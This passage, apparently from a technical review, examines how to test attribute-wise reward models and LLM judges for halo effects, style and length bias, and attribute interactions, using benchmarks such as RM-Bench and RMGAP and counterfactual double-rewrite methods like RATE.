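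Language-model judges, which grade a response by following written instructions, raise the same question. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyses 12,000 judgments in which GPT-4o graded responses for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The paper uses factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many grades. The grades for correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Together with the smaller factors, these loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style. Perhaps GPT-4o gave credit for style when it graded correctness, or perhaps the better language models in the comparison wrote answers that were more accurate and more polished.

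A low correlation is also hard to interpret. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a paper on feedback to students, humans rated 200 pieces of feedback on several dimensions of quality, and some of those ratings correlated positively. When a language model rated 2,000 pieces, most pairs of dimensions had correlations near zero. The model may have distinguished the dimensions better than the people did, or it may have missed real connections between them.

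### Halo and residual halo

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression, or one striking attribute, influences the other ratings. Someone who likes a fluent answer may give it a higher grade for accuracy without checking the facts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on this effect in human raters, dating back to 1920, as a reason to have its judges assess each criterion separately.

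HelpSteer2's figures hint that raters' errors on correctness and helpfulness are correlated. Suppose each rating is a true value plus an error. If the errors for two attributes are independent, the correlation between the ratings cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}$, where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from the true values. Agreement between single raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.793 for correctness and 0.791 for helpfulness. If we use kappa as a rough estimate of $\rho$ for one rater, the average of three raters has $\rho = 3\kappa/(1+2\kappa) \approx 0.92$ for both attributes, so the correlation should be at most about 0.92. The observed correlation was 0.943. The margin is small, but it suggests that raters who graded a response too high for correctness also tended to grade it too high for helpfulness. Halo would cause this, but so would missing a factual error,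 which leads a rater to overrate both.

Grades on different criteria can correlate without halo, because a good essay deserves high grades on most criteria and a strict rater gives low grades on all of them. To measure halo more directly, researchers use a statistical model to remove the effects of overall quality and rater severity. The correlation that remains among one rater's grades is called residual halo.

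Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied this method to 12 language models from four providers. The study was pre-registered, meaning that the hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before data collection. Each model graded 977 Portuguese essays written for practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times over. The exam has five competencies, each graded from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The statistical model, known as a many-facet Rasch model, gives the odds of each grade against the one below it:

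$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$, $\alpha_j$ the severity of judge $j$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of competency $d$, $\rho_r$ an adjustment for the repetition and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching grade $k$. The fitted model predicts a grade for every case. Suppose it predicts 120 on two competencies and a judge gives 160 on both. One such essay is weak evidence, but if the judge's grades on the two competencies usually differ from the predictions in the same direction, the judge's impression of the essay is probably affecting both grades. Sunkavalli calculated the correlation between these differences for all ten pairs of competencies and averaged the results.

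Residual halo averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The study compared the judges with trained human raters, who scored two sets of English essays from an older American corpus. The human raters' values were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and about 0.26 on the other, with a pooled baseline of 0.148. The judges' average exceeded that baseline by 0.116, just over the pre-registered margin of 0.10.

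However, the judges and the humans had graded different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. So Sunkavalli had language models grade the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and fitted one statistical model to all the grades for each set.

| | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
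| Essay set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This time the comparison gave the opposite result, and no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the original result and considers the question unresolved.

The humans' residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the language models' grades were added to the calibration, even though the human grades were unchanged. A plausible reason is that when only two people grade an essay, the calibration model includes much of their shared impression in its estimate of the essay's quality. When many language models are added, their grades largely determine that estimate, and the humans' shared departures from it count as residuals. A residual halo of 0.264 therefore depends on the calibration as well as the judge, and we can't compare it with a value from a differently calibrated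 study.

In a further experiment, six of the cheaper models graded 125 essays again, with a separate request for each competency, and the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Since the essays were the same, grading all the competencies together probably caused some of the original halo. The heads of a reward model don't take each other's scores as input, so they cannot show this effect while scoring. They can still learn halo from their labels, because a rater who scores all five HelpSteer attributes for one response is working much like a judge that grades five competencies at once.

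### Verdicts that change with the list of criteria

A judge's verdict on one criterion in a rubric, or list of criteria, should not depend on the others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines the criteria as "mutually independent units". *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether judges' verdicts are independent by keeping the response fixed and changing the rubric. Its experiments compare verdicts on a criterion judged alone and within a full rubric, compare short rubrics with longer ones, shuffle the order of the criteria, or add criteria from an unrelated conversation.

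On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them alone or with the full list. Because the lists were long, all the verdicts stayed the same for only 36% of conversations. Random variation explains little of this, since each judge's results matched at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same task with a different random seed. Even with only three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B gave identical scores in both conditions for just 41% of responses.

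This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the response stays the same, so a real association between attributes cannot explain the change in verdict. But the experiment doesn't show which verdict was right. The paper's remedy trains a judge to give the same verdicts in a list as it gives alone, which would also preserve any mistakes it makes alone.

An attribute-wise reward model takes no list of criteria as input, so reordering a list can't change its correctness score. But if a language model produced the training labels by rating all the attributes in one pass to save money, some of its ratings would depend on which other attributes it was rating. Developers could check a sample of the labels by requesting each rating separately.

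### Reading attributes inside the network

Another method that needs little compute is to test whether each attribute can be predicted from the network's internal values. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench for this purpose. They freeze a reward model, take the list of numbers it computes for a prompt and response, and train a small linear classifier, or probe, to predict one attribute from that list. Most of the models they tested output only a single overall score, so the probes test for attributes that these models don't score separately.

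The benchmark has six attributes. Ratings for five come from HelpSteer, and data for the sixth, harmlessness, come from a safety dataset. The easy version merges the grades into two classes and the hard version into three. The table compares the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B with a baseline built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Baseline, easy | GPM, easy | Baseline, hard | GPM, hard |
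|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 75.6 | 87.3 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 64.1 | 71.8 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 56.1 | 59.6 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 61.9 | 63.0 |

Huo and colleagues found no model that ranked high on every attribute. Correctness was hard to predict, and the probes chose the right one of three classes barely half the time. The high figures for complexity are somewhat suspect, because five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on the easy version. That would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the probes nearly always predicted it.

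The researchers also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each one to train a language model. The probe accuracies correlated above 0.8 with the language models' success on the matching attribute. But more training data probably improved all the attributes at once, so this result doesn't establish that higher correctness-probe accuracy specifically predicts more correct answers.

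Even an accurate probe would not show that a head scores a new combination correctly. The probe learns from ordinary responses, so it can rely on any feature that tends to accompany correctness in them, such as polish or a suitable length. Failures on a rare combination also hardly affect the probe's accuracy. For example, MRMBench tests correctness on 1,038 responses. If 30 of them were long and wrong and the probe misjudged every one, its accuracy would fall by about 3 percentage points, roughly the gap between the two models in the table.

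The probe is also separate from the head. A network may contain all the information needed to recognise a long wrong answer while the head's coefficients combine that information badly. *reward-lens* found a similar gap inside ArmoRM when it ranked the network's parts first by their apparent contribution to the reward, and then by how much the reward changed when each part's activity was replaced with its activity on another response. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.03. The test used only one pair of responses per attribute, so the evidence is thin, but it illustrates how a part can appear important without having much effect on the score.

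### A faulty head with an ordinary correlation

The three invented correctness heads introduced at the start illustrate the limits of correlation. Head A gave a bonus for length, Head B scored everything near 2.5 and Head C overrated only long wrong answers. We can calculate the correlation between each head's scores and length, coded as 0 for short and 1 for long. The middle column uses the three combinations that occur in training, in equal numbers.

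| | Without long wrong answers | With long wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Head A | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Head B | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Head C | 0.50 | 0.41 |

On familiar responses, only Head A's correlation differs from that of the human ratings. Head C's differs only when the missing combination is included. Head B's matches in both columns despite its large errors, because correlation doesn't depend on the level or spread of the scores. Similarly, all 12 of Sunkavalli's judges correlated between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human totals, yet their average scores differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000.

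Head A's higher correlation would not by itself prove a fault either. Random errors weaken the correlations among human ratings, and a head that has learned to predict the average rating leaves most of those errors out. Scores from two accurate heads could therefore correlate more strongly than the ratings used to train them. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness was 0.50, or about 0.62 after correcting for disagreement between raters under the same assumptions as before.

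Correlations between attribute scores can help a tester choose which combinations to test, but they can't show that a head has failed. For heads trained on HelpSteer2, the obvious combinations to test are correct but unhelpful responses and correct but incoherent ones. To check how well the heads score these, a tester has to collect or write such responses, or edit one attribute of existing ones, and compare the scores with careful human ratings.

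## Test sets that cross attributes with each other

A crossed test set gives each prompt answers that cover every combination of the chosen attribute values. If the attributes are correctness and length, each prompt gets four answers: right and short, right and long, wrong and short, and wrong and long. A quarter of the answers are therefore long and wrong, a combination that ordinary responses may not include often enough to test.

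All four answers should respond to the same prompt. If the long wrong answers came from harder prompts, a low score for them might reflect the prompt. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows a related problem with language-model judges. When each item appeared in only one style, the statistical model could not separate a judge's preference for a style from the quality of the items written in it. Presenting the same content in several styles removed this ambiguity in all 24 pools of items.

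The number of answers needed grows quickly with each attribute added. Five attributes with two values each require 32 answers per prompt, so crossing two or three is more practical.

### The interaction, in scores and in ratings

Let $s(c,\ell)$ be a head's score, with $c = 1$ for a right answer and $\ell = 1$ for a long one. The interaction is

$$I = s(1,1) - s(1,0) - s(0,1) + s(0,0) = \big[s(1,1) - s(0,1)\big] - \big[s(1,0) - s(0,0)\big]$$

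The second form is easier to read. It takes the score gap between right and wrong long answers and subtracts the gap between right and wrong short ones. Anything that adds equally to all four scores cancels, and so does a length bonus that is the same for right and wrong answers.

These are the results for the three invented correctness heads:

| | Average effect of being right | Average effect of length | Interaction |
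|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Head C | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

For Head C, the interaction is 4 − 4 − 3 + 1 = −2. Being right adds 3 points to a short answer but only 1 to a long one. The rules $f_\lambda$ that fitted the three familiar combinations have an interaction of $-\lambda$, so the crossed set measures exactly what those training data left undetermined. Heads A and B have faults but no interaction, so a tester needs the other two columns as well.

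An interaction in a head's scores is an error only if careful human ratings don't show the same interaction. If raters give the long wrong answer a 2 because most of its claims are true, the interaction in the human ratings is 4 − 4 − 2 + 1 = −1, and Head C's error in the interaction shrinks from −2 to −1.

Human ratings can themselves contain an unwanted interaction between attributes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. They rejected an estimated 25% of short wrong answers, 54% of medium-length ones and 31% of long ones. For right answers, the estimated acceptance rates were 72%, 81% and 80%. People therefore accepted short wrong answers slightly more often than short right ones, but accepted long right answers about 10 percentage points more often than long wrong ones. These estimates are very uncertain. Still, a head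 that copied such judgments would appear to make no errors when compared with them, so the comparison needs raters who check the facts.

### Why an interaction needs more data

Suppose a tester has $n$ prompts with four answers each, and scores for the same kind of answer vary from prompt to prompt with standard deviation $\sigma$. If these variations are independent, the standard errors are

$$\text{average effect of being right: } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{interaction: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

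With $\sigma = 1$, a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 prompts for the average effect and 400 prompts, or 1,600 answers, for the interaction. If the human ratings are as noisy as the scores, estimating the difference between their interactions with the same standard error takes 800 prompts. Interactions tend to be smaller than average effects, and an interaction half as large as the average effect needs 16 times as many prompts to reach the same ratio of effect to standard error.

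This may be one reason interactions seldom appear in published results. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which crosses search models with language models in legal question answering, notes that most evaluators neither test for nor report interactions.

A test set needs all four combinations of correctness and length, because more data on three of them can't replace the fourth. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests language-model judges on correct and flawed answers in plain, polished and length-padded versions, but it pads only the flawed answers, to roughly twice their length. If a judge begins to prefer the padded flawed answer, it may favour length in general, like Head A, or only in wrong answers, like Head C. Distinguishing the two would require padded correct answers.

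### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known crossed test set for reward models. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong answers | Average length of right answers in tokens (concise, detailed, formatted) |
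|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o inserts a factual error | 40, 351, 423 |
| Safety | 441 | Refusing a harmless request or complying with a harmful one | 25, 172, 385 |
| Mathematics | 529 | GPT-4o's own failed attempts | 319, 500, 720 |
| Code | 228 | GPT-4o's programs that fail tests | 503, 628, 664 |

The total is 1,327 prompts, as in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Liu and colleagues also mention 183 chat prompts in their text, and their published chat percentages fit that number rather than 129, so the chat set apparently shrank after they ran the models.

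Human annotators checked the chat answers, while programs were checked with unit tests and calculations against known solutions. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers in the formatted style, then removed the formatting to make the detailed version and summarised that to make the concise one. Such rewriting can change more than the style. Detailed chat answers are almost nine times as long as concise ones, but in code the difference is only 25%, so the code domain hardly tests the effect of length.

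One chat prompt is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The right answer describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". In a version of this example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the short wrong answer 4.47, the short right answer 4.48 and a longer wrong answer 4.66, so adding a clause raised the score more than correcting the error did.

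Each right answer meets each wrong answer to the same prompt, which makes nine comparisons. The reward model succeeds at a comparison if it gives the right answer the higher score, so guessing would succeed half the time. Liu and colleagues arrange the results in a 3-by-3 matrix and average them in three groups:

| Style of right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
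|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In easy ones, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in hard ones, the wrong answer is. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model, had the best average among the nearly 40 models tested in 2024, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, far below chance.

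A drop from easy to hard shows that style affects the score, but not that there is an interaction. Here are the average score gaps between right and wrong answers for two of the invented heads, using only short and long answers:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Head C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The two profiles are nearly the same, although Head A has no interaction and Head C has a large one. This is because the easy and hard gaps always average to the normal gap, so they contain no information about the interaction. The interaction appears in the differences between the diagonal cells, such as the gap among detailed answers minus the gap among concise ones, and normal accuracy averages those differences away. Anyone with the raw RM-Bench scores could compute the interaction in a few lines of code.

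### Separate heads on RM-Bench

Most RM-Bench results concern one overall score per response, but Liu and colleagues also examined separate attribute scores for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, NVIDIA's attribute-wise model trained on HelpSteer2. They plotted its correctness scores against its verbosity scores for concise and detailed answers, both right and wrong. If the model scored both attributes well, the four kinds of answer would fall into the four corners of the plot.

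Correctness scores for right and wrong answers separated clearly only in safety. In mathematics and code they overlapped heavily, so the score often failed to distinguish correct solutions from faulty ones. Safety was an easier test, because a refusal and instructions for robbing a bank differ in almost every sentence, while a faulty program may differ from a correct one in a single line.

This is direct and discouraging evidence about a correctness head, but it comes from a scatter plot without an estimate of the interaction. Heavy overlap could mean that the head misjudges both short and long answers, which would be a general weakness like Head B's, not a failure on a particular combination. Liu and colleagues also did not check which combinations the training data lacked. HelpSteer2 excluded prompts containing code, so the head's trouble with programs may come from the unfamiliar subject.

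Zhang and colleagues later trained an attribute-wise model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on RM-Bench. For each head, they calculated the average score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The scores are normalised, so the differences are not in rating points.

| Correctness head: right minus wrong | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HelpSteer2 ratings only | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
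| Trained jointly with 40,000 overall preferences | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The first head could not, on average, distinguish right from wrong answers in the same style. It did react to style, unexpectedly giving plainer answers higher correctness scores. Joint training on overall preferences produced a head that favoured right answers by about the same amount at all three levels. This is the best published sign that training can remove the general influence of style from a correctness score. The gap between right and wrong answers could still depend on their style, since gaps of 0.83 among concise answers, 0.43 among detailed ones and 0.03 among formatted ones would give the same three averages.

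The verbosity heads in this experiment are harder to trust. In the model trained on ratings alone, the average verbosity gap never exceeded 0.05 in either direction, so the head barely responded to differences in length and formatting that the complexity head detected easily. After joint training, the verbosity gap was −0.30 on easy comparisons and 0.33 on hard ones, so shorter and plainer answers got higher verbosity scores in both cases. In HelpSteer, a high verbosity grade means a wordy answer. Unless Zhang and colleagues reversed the scale for this analysis, joint training seems to have shifted the head away from measuring verbosity and towards measuring what people prefer.

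### Scores since 2024

Overall scores on RM-Bench have risen substantially. In the table below, the first row comes from Liu and colleagues, the next three from *Open Rubric System* (2026), and the last from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

| Model | Kind of score | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Single | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| ArmoRM | Combined reward from 19 heads | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
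| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Combined reward from 5 heads | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-4B-Hybrid | Single | 84.7 | 83.9 | 84.9 |

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists another version of the Skywork V2 model, labelled 40M, at 97.6, 96.9 and 93.5. Models that write out their reasoning have also caught up, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5 for one of them. The 2024 claim that reward models do no better than chance when style favours the wrong answer is therefore out of date.

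The attribute-wise models in the table are older, and comparable recent results for separate heads are lacking. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies for ArmoRM of 92.4% in safety, 67.8% in chat, 57.5% in mathematics and 53.1% in code, which is much the same order as in the Nemotron plot. Published figures for the same model can also differ. Zhang and colleagues report 50.1% for ArmoRM on hard comparisons, nearly 6 points below the figure in the table, and a change in the chat prompts may explain part of the difference.

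A model's hard accuracy can rise without the model getting better at recognising right answers. *Patterning in Practice* changed the training of a single-score model to reduce its bias, and hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6%. But easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, and normal accuracy rose only from 70.6% to 71.2%. The model mostly lost some of its preference for elaborate answers, which is similar to removing part of Head A's bonus for length.

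### RMGAP, where the request changes

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what different users ask for. The benchmark has 1,097 items in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item contains four responses to one task, which language models wrote in different styles. Each style combines one of five levels of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Any two responses in an item must differ by at least 8 steps in total across these five dimensions, out of a possible 20.

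A language model then writes four requests, each with a different best response. In an item on the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, highly formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one fits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request also has two paraphrases, for a total of 13,164 prompts and 4,388 responses.

The same four responses appear under all four requests, so a model whose scores didn't depend on the request would get exactly 50% of pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. A general bias toward length or formality can't raise either figure. Even strong reward models evidently have trouble matching a style to a request. Of the 24 configurations tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%, and a different configuration was best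 at picking the top response, at 49.27%. The Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings of a request only 57.95% of the time.

RMGAP tests a different ability from scoring each attribute correctly. The formal response should win under one request and lose under another, but a head for formality should give it about the same score both times. (HelpSteer's verbosity is a partial exception, because raters judge it relative to the prompt.) An attribute-wise model could therefore score all five dimensions perfectly and still fail RMGAP if it combined them with fixed weights, while a single-score model could do well without any attribute scores.

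The responses are also not crossed. Each item has 4 of the 3,125 possible settings, and any two of them usually differ on several dimensions, so a wrong choice cannot be traced to one attribute. Zhou and Li control for correctness and vary only style, which leaves out long wrong answers. Their style levels are instructions given to the models that wrote the responses, and people inspected only a 20% sample of the items. Using the benchmark to test heads would require rating each response on each dimension.

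### Matched pairs from rated data

Writing a crossed test set is laborious, so a tester can instead search an existing rated dataset for two responses to the same prompt that differ on one attribute and have close grades on the others. If one response has a correctness grade of 4, the other has a 1, and their remaining grades are equal, a good correctness head should score them about 3 points apart. To estimate an interaction between correctness and length, the tester collects such pairs among long answers and among short ones, then compares the average score gaps.

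"Close" can mean several things. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies a phrase that language models habitually use in Mandarin text. It compares reward scores in a subset of edited answers whose grades are equal on all applicable dimensions, out of 24 quality dimensions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) accepts pairs of research proposals if their overall scores differ by at most 0.5 when scored without author labels. Stricter matching leaves fewer pairs but reduces the other differences between them.

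*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) uses a filter that needs only two grades per response, one for the chosen criterion and one for general quality. With $\Delta_A$ as the gap on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ as the gap in general quality, both positive, it keeps a pair if

$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) + \varepsilon} \ge 0.6$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A correctness gap of 3 and a general gap of 4 give about 0.75, so the pair stays. This is useful for selecting training data, but it doesn't match the other attributes. If the more accurate response is also clearer and much ruder, the last two differences may cancel in the general grade and the pair will pass.

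Pairs are scarce where attributes rise and fall together. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, so it offers Wang and colleagues and everyone else only one pair per prompt. Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943 in that dataset. If the relation is roughly linear and the two responses vary independently, the correctness gap between responses with equal helpfulness has a standard deviation of

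$$1.27\sqrt{2\,(1 - 0.943^2)} \approx 0.60$$

compared with about 1.8 without the matching. A gap of 2 points would then be more than three standard deviations from zero. Pairs that unusual are also more likely than others to be the product of a rater's mistake, so the tester would have to have them rated again before blaming the head.

UltraFeedback has GPT-4 ratings for four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, which gives 384,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt. *CoPL* (2025) describes a subset that leaves out pairs where every attribute rating favours the same response. In the remaining pairs, one response may be more helpful and the other more honest. These pairs are a good place to look for unusual combinations of attributes, provided that people check GPT-4's ratings, but they don't isolate a single attribute.

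Existing datasets may contain few usable pairs for a rare combination such as long wrong answers. Suppose that 2% of responses in a dataset of HelpSteer2's size are long and wrong and 18% are long and right. If the two responses to a prompt are independent, 2 × 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.72% of the prompts have one of each, which makes 72 pairs. If a quarter of those also match on coherence and complexity, 18 are left. With $\sigma = 1$, their average gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/18} \approx 0.33$, which is small enough to detect an error as large as Head C's 2 points but too large to distinguish an error of half a point from noise. If the dataset lacks a combination entirely, somebody has to write the answers.

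## Editing one attribute and watching every score

A tester who has no long wrong answers can make one by having a language model lengthen a short wrong answer without changing its claims. The reward model then scores both versions. If the correctness score rises by 2 points but careful raters see no gain in accuracy, the correctness head is responding to length.

A counterfactual edit rewrites an answer to approximate what it would have been if only one attribute were different. The prompt, topic and main argument stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the score. Matched pairs from a rated dataset offer weaker control because two independently written answers also differ in ways that nobody graded.

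Edits rarely change only one thing. It is hard, for example, to make a text longer without adding a claim. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model asked to pad sentences added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. At least two of the three annotators thought that 67.4% of a batch of 46 edits had changed how much the sentence claimed. Revising the instructions three times did not solve the problem. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list cut the share to 10.9%, but one annotator still saw a change in 32 of the 46 new edits, while the other two hardly ever did. People evidently disagree about whether a more precise description also claims more.

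These unintended differences are called off-target changes. If the rewriter corrects spelling while lengthening an answer, a higher score may be due to the corrected spelling.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a method that tolerates some off-target changes. They want to know how much an attribute $W$ affects a reward $R$, where $W$ is 1 for responses that have the attribute and 0 for those that don't. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of a response that differ in nothing else. The average treatment effect is

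$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

Only one of the two versions exists, so the other has to be approximated. The naive method subtracts the average reward of responses without the attribute from the average reward of those with it. This difference also includes the effects of whatever else accompanies the attribute in the data. A single-rewrite estimate compares the reward of each response with that of an edited version, so it includes the effects of any unintended changes made in the edit.

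RATE edits the response, edits the result back to the original value, and compares the two rewritten texts. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. For a response that starts with $W=1$, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For a response that starts with $W=0$, the edits happen in reverse order. If the rewriter always corrects spelling, both texts in the comparison have correct spelling, so the correction cancels out.

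One of the paper's examples is a film review full of typos. The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should be irrelevant to its quality.

| Version | First word | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It" | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great" | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It" | None | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate for the effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but this difference is a penalty for the typos. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. A second review, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1 in its three versions. Averaged over both reviews, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.05.

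### Experiments with a roughly known answer

Reber and colleagues ran this comparison on a large set of film reviews, using GPT-4o to rewrite them. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. The true effect of the first letter should be close to zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

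In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated how much length affected its output. They expected almost no effect, assuming that length and sentiment weren't strongly correlated in the classifier's training data. They used about 9,000 reviews in eleven different mixes. The first had equal numbers of long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative reviews. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed drastically with the mix, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero. The double-rewrite estimate remained stable even in the last mix, because the rewriter created the two missing combinations.

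A third experiment used HelpSteer responses and ArmoRM. The effect of helpfulness on the reward was unknown, but it should not depend on how strongly helpfulness and complexity correlate in the test data. The naive estimate rose with that correlation, while the rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant. This is the closest RATE comes to measuring attribute-wise scores, but it measured only ArmoRM's combined reward, so a change could come from any of the 19 heads.

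### Is the preference for length real?

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the naive estimate. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. They also examined NCSOFT, which was designed to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length. Its improvement on length looked smaller under RATE, and it may have begun to penalise complexity by accident.

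The paper's appendix gives ArmoRM's rewards for eight randomly chosen forum answers and their rewrites. One answer, a casual, uncapitalised post about the history of shooter games, scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the version that GPT-4o shortened again scored 0.147. A single rewrite therefore gives a length effect of 0.038, but about 0.03 of that increase remains when the text is short again, so most of it was probably for the tidier writing. Across all eight answers, the average length effect falls from 0.019 with one rewrite to 0.002 with two.

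Some preference for length may remain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also used double rewrites, and the models tested chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. If the score differences are roughly normally distributed, that is an average advantage of only about a quarter of their standard deviation, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict. The edits may also have added content. In the paper's example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise is lengthened by adding jogging, cycling and at least 30 minutes a day. A reward model could reasonably score the longer version higher for those details.

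### What the double rewrite assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide a response's attributes into the edited attribute $W$, the attributes $Z$ that the rewriter never changes, and the attributes $\xi$ that it may change by accident.

The double-rewrite estimate assumes that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter edits $W$. Typo correction satisfies this assumption if GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions. The assumption fails in one of the paper's own examples, where GPT-4o was supposed to make a response about a college degree sound negative, but changed what the degree "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o restored the positive tone. The estimate therefore attributes a change of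 0.070 to sentiment, although the negative version also reversed the facts. Length edits are prone to the same problem if lengthening adds facts and shortening removes them.

They also assume that the reward is additive with respect to the accidental changes:

$$R(x, W, Z, \xi) = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_\xi(x, \xi)$$

Let $\tilde\xi$ and $\tilde{\tilde\xi}$ be the accidental attributes after one and two rewrites. For a response that starts with $W=1$, the expected difference is

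$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_\xi(x,\tilde{\tilde\xi})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R_\xi(x,\tilde\xi)\big]$$

The last two terms cancel because both sets of accidental attributes have the same distribution. This leaves the effect of $W$ on the original response, since under additivity that effect is the same for every value of $\xi$.

The first term in the additive formula can still contain an interaction between $W$ and $Z$, so RATE can accommodate a head that rewards length only in wrong answers if the rewriter never changes correctness. The assumption excludes interactions between the accidental changes and either $W$ or $Z$. This matters for long, polished, wrong answers because language models tend to add polish when they rewrite text.

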